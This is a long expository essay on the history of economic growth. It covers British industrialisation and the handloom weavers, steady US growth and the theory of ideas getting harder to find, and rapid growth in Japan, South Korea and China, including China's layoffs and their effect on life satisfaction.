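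Suppose pay and the cost of living stay the same, while output per worker rises 25% and the price of that output falls 20%. Sales per worker are unchanged (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and so is labour's share, but workers can buy no more than before. Something like this happened in cotton, where export prices fell rapidly and foreign customers received part of the benefit. Crafts also finds that profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, mostly at the expense of landowners.

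Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New machinery raised the demand for capital, and therefore profits. Factory owners saved much of those profits, and by mid-century their investment had caught up with what the technology required. Wages then rose with output. His model reproduces the two phases well, but he uses it to explain a fall in labour's share of income that Crafts does not find.

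Bouscasse and colleagues instead blame population growth, which held wages down because land was still scarce. Crafts agrees that population growth mattered. By 1820 England had about 35% more people than if its population had grown only as fast as the older economy could support at constant wages. In earlier centuries, he calculates, an excess that large would have cut real wages by a quarter. An 11.6% increase since 1770 looks good by comparison. Both explanations concern average wages, but some workers' pay fell sharply.

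### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Machine spinning at first created work for weavers, who had to turn the flood of cheap yarn into cloth. They worked on handlooms, usually at home, and a merchant paid them by the piece. Plain weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start. By the early nineteenth century about one British man in ten wove cotton, according to Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, from which these figures come:

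| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers (thousands) | Power looms (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | 37 | – |
| 1806 | 0% | 184 | under 1 |
| 1812 | 1% | 208 | 2.4 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240 | 14 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188 | 109 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60 | 225 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10 | 400 |

The clergyman Edmund Cartwright built the first power loom in the mid-1780s and spent about £30,000 on the project without producing a profitable loom. The first commercial model, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, wove at about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. It could compete because it ran for longer hours, factory owners hired women at lower pay to run it, and a new machine for preparing the yarn let each woman run two looms.

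Handloom weavers' high earnings also gave inventors a reason to replace them. Allen calculates that at the weavers' earnings of 1800–1817, a power loom broke even at 33 passes of the shuttle per minute, and Horrocks's managed 35. If weavers' earnings had stayed at their pre-boom level relative to those of building labourers, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes per minute, a speed engineers did not reach until around 1820. Irish linen supports the argument. Weavers in Ulster, where labour was cheap, still worked by hand in the 1840s, although cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Manufacturers there began to switch after the Famine had reduced the workforce and raised wages.

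In England, average weekly pay for handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. They earned twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806, but less than them by 1820. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

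Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the power loom, but it was probably not the only cause. More than half of the fall had happened by 1820, when handlooms still made nine tenths of the cloth. The number of weavers had grown by 30% since 1806, so crowding probably pushed pay down before machines did. Allen estimates incomes from the prices of cloth and yarn and finds that the good years lasted until 1817, in which case the power loom would account for more of the decline.

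Weavers were slow to leave the trade even as their pay fell. Some valued their independence and disliked factory discipline, but many also had no other work to move to. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, spinning was already mechanised, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Handloom weavers therefore worked longer hours for less money. Someone who took up weaving at 15 in 1800, near the peak, would have seen pay fall by more than half before turning 36, and at 60 would have belonged to a trade that had lost three quarters of its members.

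Handloom weaving took about 75 years to disappear almost completely after Cartwright's first loom. The number of weavers kept rising for the first half of that time, but two thirds of those who remained in 1835 were gone within ten years. That decline seems too fast to have come only from young people choosing other work. One of Britain's largest occupations collapsed even though output per worker was growing by less than 0.4% a year.

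### Machine-breaking and late reforms

The best-known protests began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, when stocking makers smashed the knitting frames of employers who cut their pay or made cheap, shoddy goods. They wrote threatening letters in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The frame was over two hundred years old, so these Luddites objected to how employers used it rather than to a new invention. In 1812 the protests spread to Yorkshire, where wool finishers attacked new shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills with power looms. People feared power looms well before the looms had most of their effects, since they then wove only about 1% of British cotton cloth.

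Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The last major Luddite attack came in 1816. In 1826, Lancashire crowds destroyed about a thousand power looms in a few days, but by 1832 Britain had 100,000 of them.

Laws that helped workers took much longer. The table counts the years from 1771, when Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford.

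| Response | First step | Stronger measure | Years after 1771 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acts | 1802: limits on apprentices' hours | 1833: inspectors and shorter hours for children | 62 |
| Trade unions | 1824: end of the general ban | 1871: secure legal status | 100 |
| Schooling | 1833: first state grant | 1880: compulsory attendance | 109 |

Poor relief already existed, and from 1795 many parishes in the south topped up low wages. But Parliament refused weavers a minimum wage in 1808. In 1834, when roughly 200,000 handloom weavers remained, it made relief harsher and tried to require people fit to work to enter a workhouse to get help.

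Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gained little at first partly because they had no power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many from weaving districts, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and troops broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. It is harder to show that reform caused the later improvement, because average wages were rising by the 1840s, decades before unions had secure legal status or children had to attend school. New kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Johnson date from the railway age of the 1830s onwards, fit the timing better.

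### What people noticed at the time

Britain had no official growth figures in 1800. The first census took place in 1801, and private individuals estimated national income. Allen cites three contemporary estimates for the turn of the century, which range from £204 million to £243 million. The highest is 19% above the lowest, a larger difference than the 16% rise in output per worker between 1770 and 1820.

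Even with good yearly statistics, an observer could have lived through the acceleration without being able to show that it had happened. If harvests, wars and slumps typically moved growth three percentage points above or below its average, the difference between two thirty-year averages would be uncertain by about 0.8 points. That is almost as much as the growth rate of output per worker rose from the late eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth.

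Some signs appeared earlier in particular activities. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (a 2025 paper on British publications) distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from instructions for making things. Both grew markedly faster by the mid-eighteenth century, especially the instructions. Anyone in a cotton town could also see the mills. But the effects on workers differed so much between trades that a single example could mislead.

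Cotton spinning misled economists in this way. After riots in 1779, protests against spinning machines died down because weaving absorbed the displaced workers, and many economists expected other machines to be as harmless. They overlooked the rural women who had spun wool at home and, as Allen describes, lost that income without a replacement. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, shared the optimism and told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

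Two years later, in a new chapter "On Machinery", Ricardo said he had changed his mind. He imagined an employer who spends £13,000 a year on workers and makes a profit of £2,000. One year the employer sets half the workers to build a machine, so the rest produce only £7,500 worth of food and other necessities instead of £15,000. After taking the usual profit, the employer has £5,500 left to pay workers the next year. With the machine, the employer still makes £2,000 a year, but more than half of the jobs are gone. Ricardo thought that in practice machines would arrive gradually and higher savings would create new work, and he did not want the state to discourage the use of machines.

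Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind about machinery, since he entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee that dealt with poor relief. They have no direct proof, and Ricardo had already heard the writer John Barton make a similar argument that machinery could hurt workers in 1817 and rejected it. Power looms still wove only about a tenth of the cloth when Ricardo described how this harm could occur.

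Ricardo was less successful at predicting growth as a whole, which he expected to end in a stationary state. As the population grew, farmers would have to use poorer land, food would become more expensive, and landowners would take a growing share of income until profits were too low to justify new investment. Malthus thought population growth would keep wages near subsistence, while Marx expected wages to stagnate because machines would replace workers.

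The stationary state did not arrive. Rent's share of national income fell, and the rate of profit rose. Allen estimates that it went from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the 1850s, while Crafts puts it at 17% by 1860. Engels published his account of stagnant wages at about the time they began to rise steadily. In 1848 John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the next generation, wrote that Britain was on the verge of the stationary state. Output per worker was then growing faster than in any earlier period of the Industrial Revolution.

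## The United States since 1870: new technologies and steady growth

The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy around the end of the nineteenth century. Its record is the main evidence against the idea that growth speeds up simply because an economy gets larger. Output per person rose nearly 17-fold, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Americans adopted electric light, cars, antibiotics and computers in that time, yet growth was no faster at the end than at the beginning.

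The US population grew about eightfold over the same period, so total output increased more than a hundredfold. If growth had depended on size as in Roodman's equation, which has an exponent of 0.55, the growth rate would have risen more than twelvefold. Roodman fitted the equation to the world rather than to one country, but the world economy also grew many times larger, and US growth did not speed up.

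### A forecast from 1929

An economist in 1929 who assumed that US output per person would keep growing at its average rate since 1880 would have overestimated its 1987 level by only about 5%, according to Jones (1995) in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that growth averaged 2.2% in the 1950s and 1960s and about 1.7% from 1970 to 1994. But the fast and slow periods roughly cancel out, and in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023), a straight line at 2% still fits the data up to 2022. Official estimates show total output growing by nearly 3% in 2023 and 2024 and by a little over 2% in 2025. After subtracting population growth, that is roughly 1.5 to 2% per person, close to the old trend.

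Annual growth varies so much that statistical tests on it are weak. Jones's best estimate of the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 was an increase of 0.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9. In principle, the underlying growth rate could have risen by nearly two points and been masked by bad luck. That luck would have had to be severe, since an extra 1.9 points a year for 37 years would have made output per person twice as high as it would otherwise have been. The record therefore can't exclude a small acceleration, but it rules out a twelvefold one.

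### Five times the researchers, no faster growth

Around 1990, economists including Paul Romer built models in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. In the United States, the number of scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In these models, productivity growth should have increased fivefold, but Jones found no upward trend. In Japan, the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987 while productivity growth fell.

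One objection is that ideas cross borders, so a country's growth may not depend on its own researchers. Jones answered that treating the United States, Japan, France and Germany as a single economy would not explain the steady growth, because research had expanded in all four. Some other change might also have held growth back by just enough to offset the extra research. Jones considered such a coincidence close to miraculous, since the offsetting force would have had to grow exponentially too.

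Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep growth going. They started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort by dividing R&D spending by the pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of these workers the money could have hired, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers because they earn less. Since the 1930s, research effort across the US economy had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had fallen by somewhat less than half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

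Their results for narrower fields mostly point the same way. The ranges for crops come from two different counts of research spending.

| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | Productivity growth | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
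| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Growth in yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Growth in yields | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21, or no decline |
| Drugs, 1970–2015 | New types of molecule | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved per clinical trial | −7.2% | 10 |

Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for over four decades, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Other reasonable choices about which firms' research to count give factors between 8 and 26.

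The figure for the whole economy is less informative than it looks. Growth was fairly steady, so almost any increase in research spending appears as a fall in research productivity. The spending also includes software, books, music and films, which nobody produces mainly to raise productivity. Individual fields are better evidence because each has a specific goal, although research productivity doesn't decline steadily in every field. Years of life saved per cancer trial were higher in the mid-1980s than in 1975 and declined only after that.

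Research might get harder within each field, such as steam, electricity or computing, without slowing the economy as a whole, as long as new fields keep opening up. Bloom and colleagues reply that a fixed number of researchers should then have been enough to keep the economy growing at a steady rate, and it wasn't.

### How ideas that get harder to find produce steady growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, developed from Romer's model, explains how research can expand enormously without raising the growth rate. Let A be the level of technology and S the number of researchers. Then

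growth rate of A = α · S · A^(−β)

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth forever. If β is positive, growth stays constant only when S increases as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy, which means that each time technology doubles, it takes more than ten times as many researchers (2^3.4) to keep it improving at the same percentage rate. Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year, so technology should have improved by about 1.3% a year (4.3/3.4), which is close to what happened.

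For chips, β is only 0.2, so each doubling requires just 15% more researchers. But the number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and these increases compound to nearly the 18-fold rise that Bloom and colleagues measured. Research productivity in the chip industry fell quickly because the technology advanced so far, even though each doubling was comparatively easy.

The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which economists usually take as given. The share of people who do research can't exceed 100%, so the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. A permanent research subsidy makes a country permanently richer but raises its growth rate only temporarily.

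On this view, US growth did not accelerate, because the number of researchers did not grow ever faster. The feedback loop that produces acceleration in Kremer's model had stopped with the demographic transition.

### Steady growth from temporary sources

If growth depends on population in the long run, 2% a year is surprisingly high. Jones divides the growth of output per person since the 1950s roughly as follows:

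| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| A larger share of resources devoted to research | 0.7 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing. Average schooling in the workforce rose by just under a year per decade during the twentieth century, and each extra year raised productivity by about 6%. But schooling can't keep rising, and recent generations have barely more education than the ones before them. White men's share of American doctors, lawyers and managers fell from 94% in 1960 to 60% in 2010, but the gains from this better use of talent will also stop once the remaining barriers are gone.

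Jones distinguishes a growth rate that happens to be constant from one that can last. If a country invests a slightly larger share of its income every year, its growth can stay at a constant high rate for decades, but growth gradually falls back once the share stops rising. He thinks the continued expansion of schooling and research has sustained growth in the United States in a similar way.

An earlier version of that 2002 paper was titled "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth". Productivity growth in private business did fall, from 1.1% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6% in 2003–2022, and the number of American researchers also grew more slowly after 2002. This supports the theory only modestly, because the theory included no start date for the slowdown and other explanations also imply a slowdown.

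The theory also has trouble explaining why the trend is so straight. Schooling, research, hiring practices and population growth changed for different reasons, and nothing in the theory requires their effects to add up to 2% growth a year for 150 years. Roodman raised this puzzle about constant growth, which continued even as US population growth declined. Jones can answer that the relevant population is everyone who might contribute to the technological frontier, including more and more people in China and India. But this is a better explanation of why growth didn't collapse than of why it stayed so even.

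### Inventions that happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), thinks growth depended on a cluster of great inventions that cannot be repeated. Electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970, but a house needs connecting to the water supply only once. Gordon's figures for output per hour of work show much more variation than output per person:

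| Period | Output per person | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The two series differ because working hours per person fell in the middle period and then rose as more women took paid jobs. The straight line for output per person does not show the fifty years in which output per hour grew unusually fast. This fits Gordon's account of a wave of inventions better than a law in which growth follows size. Bloom and colleagues note that Gordon considered the faster productivity growth between 1996 and 2004 a temporary blip and expected growth to return at best to its earlier, slower rate. The figures since 2003 have so far been consistent with his view.

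Thomas Philippon, in *Additive Growth* (2022), questions whether economists should expect productivity to grow by a constant percentage. He finds that it tends to increase by a constant amount each year. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first, 1.3% after 25 years and 1% after 50, even though people invent just as much as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, responding to Bloom and colleagues, also asks why a constant percentage should be the benchmark, since an innovation matters less to people who are already rich. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

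Additive growth accounts for only part of the recent slowdown. If productivity had kept gaining the same amount each year as in 1990–2003, its growth rate would have fallen from 1.1% to about 0.9%. Instead, it fell to 0.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to Philippon because it starts from the boom of the 1990s. Over longer periods, he finds that the size of the yearly gain has changed a few times; in the United States, it changed around 1930. Like Hanson, he sees occasional jumps in growth, but in his account percentage growth declines between them.

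### Why electric motors took forty years

The growth rate may also have stayed unchanged because new technologies spread slowly. Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within about two years, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Yet the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares reached 50% roughly two decades later.

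The delay had a lot to do with factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts. According to History News Network, factories had several floors packed around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth.

Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines, gained little. The large gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, run them at different speeds, and stop one without stopping the rest. Getting the full benefit often required a new building with a different layout, and workers had to learn new routines. Few owners would scrap a steam-powered factory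 that still worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the full transition to 1880–1930 and finds that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that manufacturing productivity growth sped up after the First World War. Thirteen of the fourteen main branches of manufacturing improved faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. So electricity did raise growth, but about forty years after the first power stations, and by then some older sources of growth were fading. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades may have kept the 2% trend going.

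David published his study when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity. He remarked that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. Productivity growth did rise in the late 1990s, as the comparison suggested it might, but the computer boom lasted less than a decade. A long delay can explain why a technology has had little effect so far, but it does not guarantee a large effect later.

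The delay gave workers and owners time to adjust. Someone who started work in 1880 would have been near retirement by the time motors supplied half of factory power. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky similarly describes 2019 as much like 2018, noticeably different from 2010, and hugely but not crazily different from 1980. He adds that people who took a few extra years to adapt could usually get away with it. At 2% annual growth, output per person in 2019 would be 2% higher than in 2018, about 20% higher than in 2010, and a little more than double its 1980 level. Karnofsky's account is one person's impression, but it suggests why growth that transforms a country within a lifetime can still feel normal.

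### What the price of light reveals

Growth may have accelerated without the statistics showing it. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus tested price statistics by measuring the cost of light itself rather than of candles, lamp oil or electricity. A worker in 1800 had to spend more than five hours' pay to buy the light that a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives off in about an hour and a quarter, while a worker in 1992 could buy it with less than a second's pay.

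Conventional price indexes missed most of this fall. They followed the prices of particular fuels and lamps, so they left out the drop in the cost of light when people switched from candles to oil and then to electricity. Nordhaus calculated that they overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 from 1800 to 1992, an error of 3.5 to 4% a year. Lighting is a small part of spending and an extreme case, but statisticians face the same problem whenever a new product replaces an old one.

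The true rise in living standards since 1870 is therefore probably larger than 17-fold. But if the statistics had missed one percentage point of growth every year, true growth would have been 3% instead of 2%, and just as steady. They could hide an acceleration only if the amount of growth they missed had increased over time. For recent decades, the usual explanation for such an increase is free online services. Jones checked this against manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, and found an even sharper slowdown than elsewhere, from 1.6% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.4% afterwards, so poor measurement probably doesn't explain most of the slowdown.

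### Eight thousand more years of 2%

Steady growth cannot continue forever either. Karnofsky calculates that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today's. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Hanson had already made the same argument with faster growth, calculating that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*).

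Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving the quality of life without using more material. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses this objection. Economic output measures value, and no law of physics sets a maximum value per atom. Karnofsky accepts that such an economy is imaginable but thinks it would require a transformation far beyond anything in history. Energy use has a firmer limit. If it grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the sun's total energy output within about 1,400 years.

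Growth may slow long before it reaches such limits. If it fell to the 0.3 points that Jones attributes to population growth, output per person would grow about 46 billionfold in 8,200 years, far less than 10^70. Even that would require a growing population, but women in high-income countries have an average of 1.7 children, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. In Jones's theory, a lasting decline in the number of researchers would eventually end growth.

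Karnofsky's calculation is strong evidence that growth cannot continue at today's rate for many thousands of years, but it does not show that growth will speed up before it slows. An economy that slows gradually would stay within the limits, and so would one that doubles every year but stops doing so within about 250 years. Karnofsky considers a gradual slowdown less likely than an explosion partly because growth has accelerated over the very long run. But that acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, so his case for an explosion depends mainly on a new cause, such as AI or copies of human minds that could do research in vast numbers.

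## Japan, South Korea and China: living with growth near ten percent

Growth of 2% a year gave Americans decades to get used to each new technology. After the Second World War, several large East Asian economies grew about four times as fast. Most histories date Japan's boom from the mid-1950s to the oil crisis of 1973. South Korea's began in the early 1960s and China's around 1980.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, use a statistical method to find the years when a country's growth changed pace, so their dates differ slightly from the usual ones. The table shows their growth rates for output per person, with the doubling times and total increases that follow from them.

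| Country and period | Yearly growth per person | Years to double | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 8 | 2.6-fold |
| South Korea, 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 11 | 3.4-fold |
| South Korea, 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 9 | 2.1-fold |
| China, 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 9 | 2.8-fold |
| China, 1991–2010 | 8.6% | 8 | 4.8-fold |

In the fastest of these periods the population also grew by about 1% a year, so total output grew by nearly 10% a year and doubled every seven or eight years.

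Someone who started work in China in 1977 would have seen average income rise about 13-fold by 2010, well before retirement age. At the American growth rate of 2%, the same increase takes about 130 years. In South Korea, average income rose sevenfold between 1962 and 1991. Japan's growth slowed to 3.4% after 1970, but if that average held until the slump of the early 1990s, income still rose about fivefold in 32 years.

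### Copying, building and leaving the farm

All three booms were catch-up growth. A new steelworks in South Korea, for instance, could start with modern furnaces from abroad instead of working through every earlier design.

In their fastest years, all three countries invested roughly a third of their output or more. Suppose a country's buildings and machines are worth two and a half times its yearly output, and 5% of them wear out each year. If it invests 20% of its output, its stock of capital grows by 3% a year, but if it invests 40%, the stock grows by 11%. This can't go on indefinitely, because once capital has grown faster than output for a while, investing the same share of output adds a smaller percentage to the stock, and more of that investment goes to replacing what wears out.

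The new factories also needed workers, most of whom came from the countryside. According to official statistics, the share of Japanese workers in farming, forestry and fishing fell from nearly half in 1950 to about a fifth in 1970. In South Korea it fell from over 60% in 1963 to under 20% in 1990, and in China from about 70% in 1978 to 37% in 2010.

Moving workers from farms to factories raises output even if nobody gets better at their job. Suppose a farm worker produces 1 unit a year and a factory worker produces 4. With 70% of workers on farms, average output is 1.9 units. With 37% on farms, it is 2.9, an increase of about half. Spread over the 32 years China took to make this shift, that is 1.3 percentage points of growth a year. The rest of the growth has to come from more equipment and better methods.

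This growth did not require faster invention. While China grew at 8.6% a year, the United States, whose methods Chinese firms were partly copying, grew no faster than usual. The East Asian record shows how quickly a society can build factories, retrain workers and put new methods to use once they exist, but it is not evidence that invention can support growth of 10% a year, let alone 30%.

### Seventy million jobs

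China's restructuring of its state-owned firms shows how much people could have to adjust when an economy grows this fast. Before it began, most city workers had what the Chinese called an "iron rice bowl". A state-owned firm employed them for life, promised jobs to their grown children, and gave them subsidised food, housing, health care, child care and a pension.

Many of these firms were inefficient and lost money. In the mid-1990s the government began to restructure them under the slogan "grasping the big and letting go of the small". It concentrated money and managers on a few thousand large firms with a lot of equipment, and supported privatising tens of thousands of small firms that relied more on labour.

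Easterlin, Wang and Wang report in *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015* that 50 million of the 78 million workers in state-owned firms lost their jobs between 1992–93 and 2004. Urban collectives, a separate group of publicly run firms, laid off another 20 million. Together, these layoffs averaged about six million a year.

China's urban unemployment rate rose from almost zero to more than 10% in the early 2000s. It reached nearly 20% among people with only a primary education but stayed below 5% among college graduates. The generation born between 1946 and 1960 had the hardest time. Nearly all of them had jobs in 1990, but by 2002 fewer than 70% did, and 21% had been forced into early retirement.

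Because benefits came from the employer, people who lost their jobs also lost their health cover and pension rights. A temporary programme supported some of them. Those who found work in private firms usually went without the old benefits, and workers who stayed in the state sector lost the guarantee of a job for life. Households had to rely more on savings and relatives, and many paid for medical treatment themselves.

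Cities also had to absorb migrants from the countryside. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of city residents whose official registration was still rural rose from 17% to 36%. At first, these migrants had little or no access to public benefits.

Output kept growing throughout because the large firms that received the money were much more productive than the small ones that shed workers. Easterlin and colleagues contrast this with Eastern Europe, where governments privatised the whole state sector and output collapsed. Mass unemployment followed in both places, but China's growth figures did not reflect it.

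In 2002, 48% of Chinese respondents in a national survey described the economy as somewhat or very bad. In 2014 only 6% did, although the economy was growing considerably more slowly by then. People were judging the economy by jobs rather than by output growth.

From 2004, roughly ten years after the restructuring started, the government slowed the layoffs, and health and pension coverage began to recover. Britain took 62 years from Arkwright's first mill to appoint factory inspectors to protect children. China could copy unemployment insurance and public pensions, as well as machines, from countries that had already tried them. Chinese society kept functioning while output doubled every seven or eight years, but millions of middle-aged workers never regained the security they had lost.

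### Life satisfaction in China since 1990

The World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Chinese average fell from 7.29 in 1990 to 6.53 in 2001, then rose to 6.76 in 2007. A later study puts it at 6.85 in 2012, still below its 1990 level, although income per person had risen at least fourfold since then.

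The loss was concentrated among the poor. In 1990, 65% of people in the bottom third of incomes answered 7 or higher, almost the same as the 68% in the top third. By 2007 the figures were 42% and 71%. The gap in self-reported good health between the two groups widened from 4 percentage points to 28. People who were over 30 in 1990 also lost much more satisfaction than those in their twenties, who found it easier to adapt and more often had a college education.

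Easterlin and colleagues attribute the fall in satisfaction to unemployment and the loss of benefits. Satisfaction was lowest when unemployment peaked, and it recovered as jobs and benefits did. Income inequality, coal use and house prices fit less well because they kept rising while satisfaction recovered. Their explanation is plausible, and the same fall and recovery took place in Eastern Europe. But the World Values Survey provides only five Chinese averages for the whole period, too few to establish a cause by themselves.

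A lot also depends on the first of those averages. Other organisations' surveys confirm the low point in the early 2000s, but they started too late to confirm the 1990 level. Easterlin and colleagues defend the 1990 figure by noting that satisfaction was high in every social group and that the Soviet Union had almost the same average, 7.26. The comparison is not decisive, because people in both countries may have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer.

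Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Does Economic Growth Raise Happiness in China?*, combined 64 samples from national surveys between 1990 and 2018 and found both the dip and an overall upward trend. The recovery seems to have continued after Easterlin's data end.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about who was unhappy. *Happiness and health in China*, by Graham, Zhou and Zhang, finds that unhappiness and mental health problems were most common among city residents, the educated and private-sector employees, the groups best placed to gain from growth. This is hard to reconcile with a fall in satisfaction mainly among the poor. Easterlin measured changes since 1990, which may partly explain the difference, because a group whose satisfaction has held up can still report more stress than others.

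### Does growth make countries happier?

The Chinese data are part of an older dispute. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but that there was little sign of countries becoming happier as they got richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. The usual explanation is that people compare themselves with others and adjust their hopes to what they have.

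Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, challenged the paradox with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied, and that there was no income above which the effect stopped. Satisfaction follows the logarithm of income:

satisfaction = a + b · ln(income)

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of income therefore adds the same amount, so a rise from $2,000 to $4,000 matters as much as one from $20,000 to $40,000. Earlier researchers had often compared satisfaction with income in dollars. On that scale the curve flattens as countries get richer, which can look like a point beyond which money no longer helps.

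They also re-examined Japan, one of the main examples of growth without greater happiness. Japanese interviewers had changed their questions over the years, for instance in 1970, when a question about life at home became one about life in general. If people give lower answers to the new wording, the average drops when the question changes, which can hide rises before and after the change. According to a summary by the economist Bates (2008), satisfaction rose strongly with income as long as the question stayed the same.

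Easterlin has long argued that short series like these mostly reflect booms and recessions, and that the link between income and satisfaction disappears over ten years or more. China gave him a better test because its income grew enough for the expected gain in satisfaction to be easy to detect. By his calculation, the differences between countries imply that a fourfold rise in income should have raised Chinese satisfaction by 0.6 to 1 point, or 0.3 to 0.5 for each doubling. At 2% growth, the expected gain over a decade would be about 0.1 point, roughly the margin of error of a single survey. Chinese satisfaction fell, and Easterlin and colleagues concluded that comparisons between countries are "a poor and misleading predictor of actual historical experience".

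The two sides are closer than this suggests. In 1990 China ranked 18th in satisfaction among 35 countries but 33rd in income, so its people were unusually satisfied for their income, perhaps because of the iron rice bowl. Higher incomes may have raised satisfaction while the loss of security lowered it by more. But if income added 0.6 to 1 point, other changes must have taken away 1 to 1.4 points by 2012 to produce the observed fall. In six European transition countries, satisfaction at its lowest had fallen by an average of 0.9 points, including the effect of collapsing incomes. Chinese employment and benefits had also partly recovered by 2012. Growth itself therefore probably raised satisfaction by less than the comparison between countries implies, though its effect need not have been zero.

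Under the logarithmic formula, satisfaction rises about four times as fast in an economy growing at 9% as in one growing at 2%, if nothing else changes. In China much else did change, and many of those changes were part of the policy that produced the growth.

### Fast growth rarely lasts

Pritchett and Summers compared each country's growth in one decade with its growth in the next and found that only about 30% of a country's lead or lag relative to the average persists. If the average country grows at 2% and another at 9%, the best guess for the faster country's growth in the next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 7, or about 4%. Economists often forecast instead that a fast-growing country will keep growing fast.

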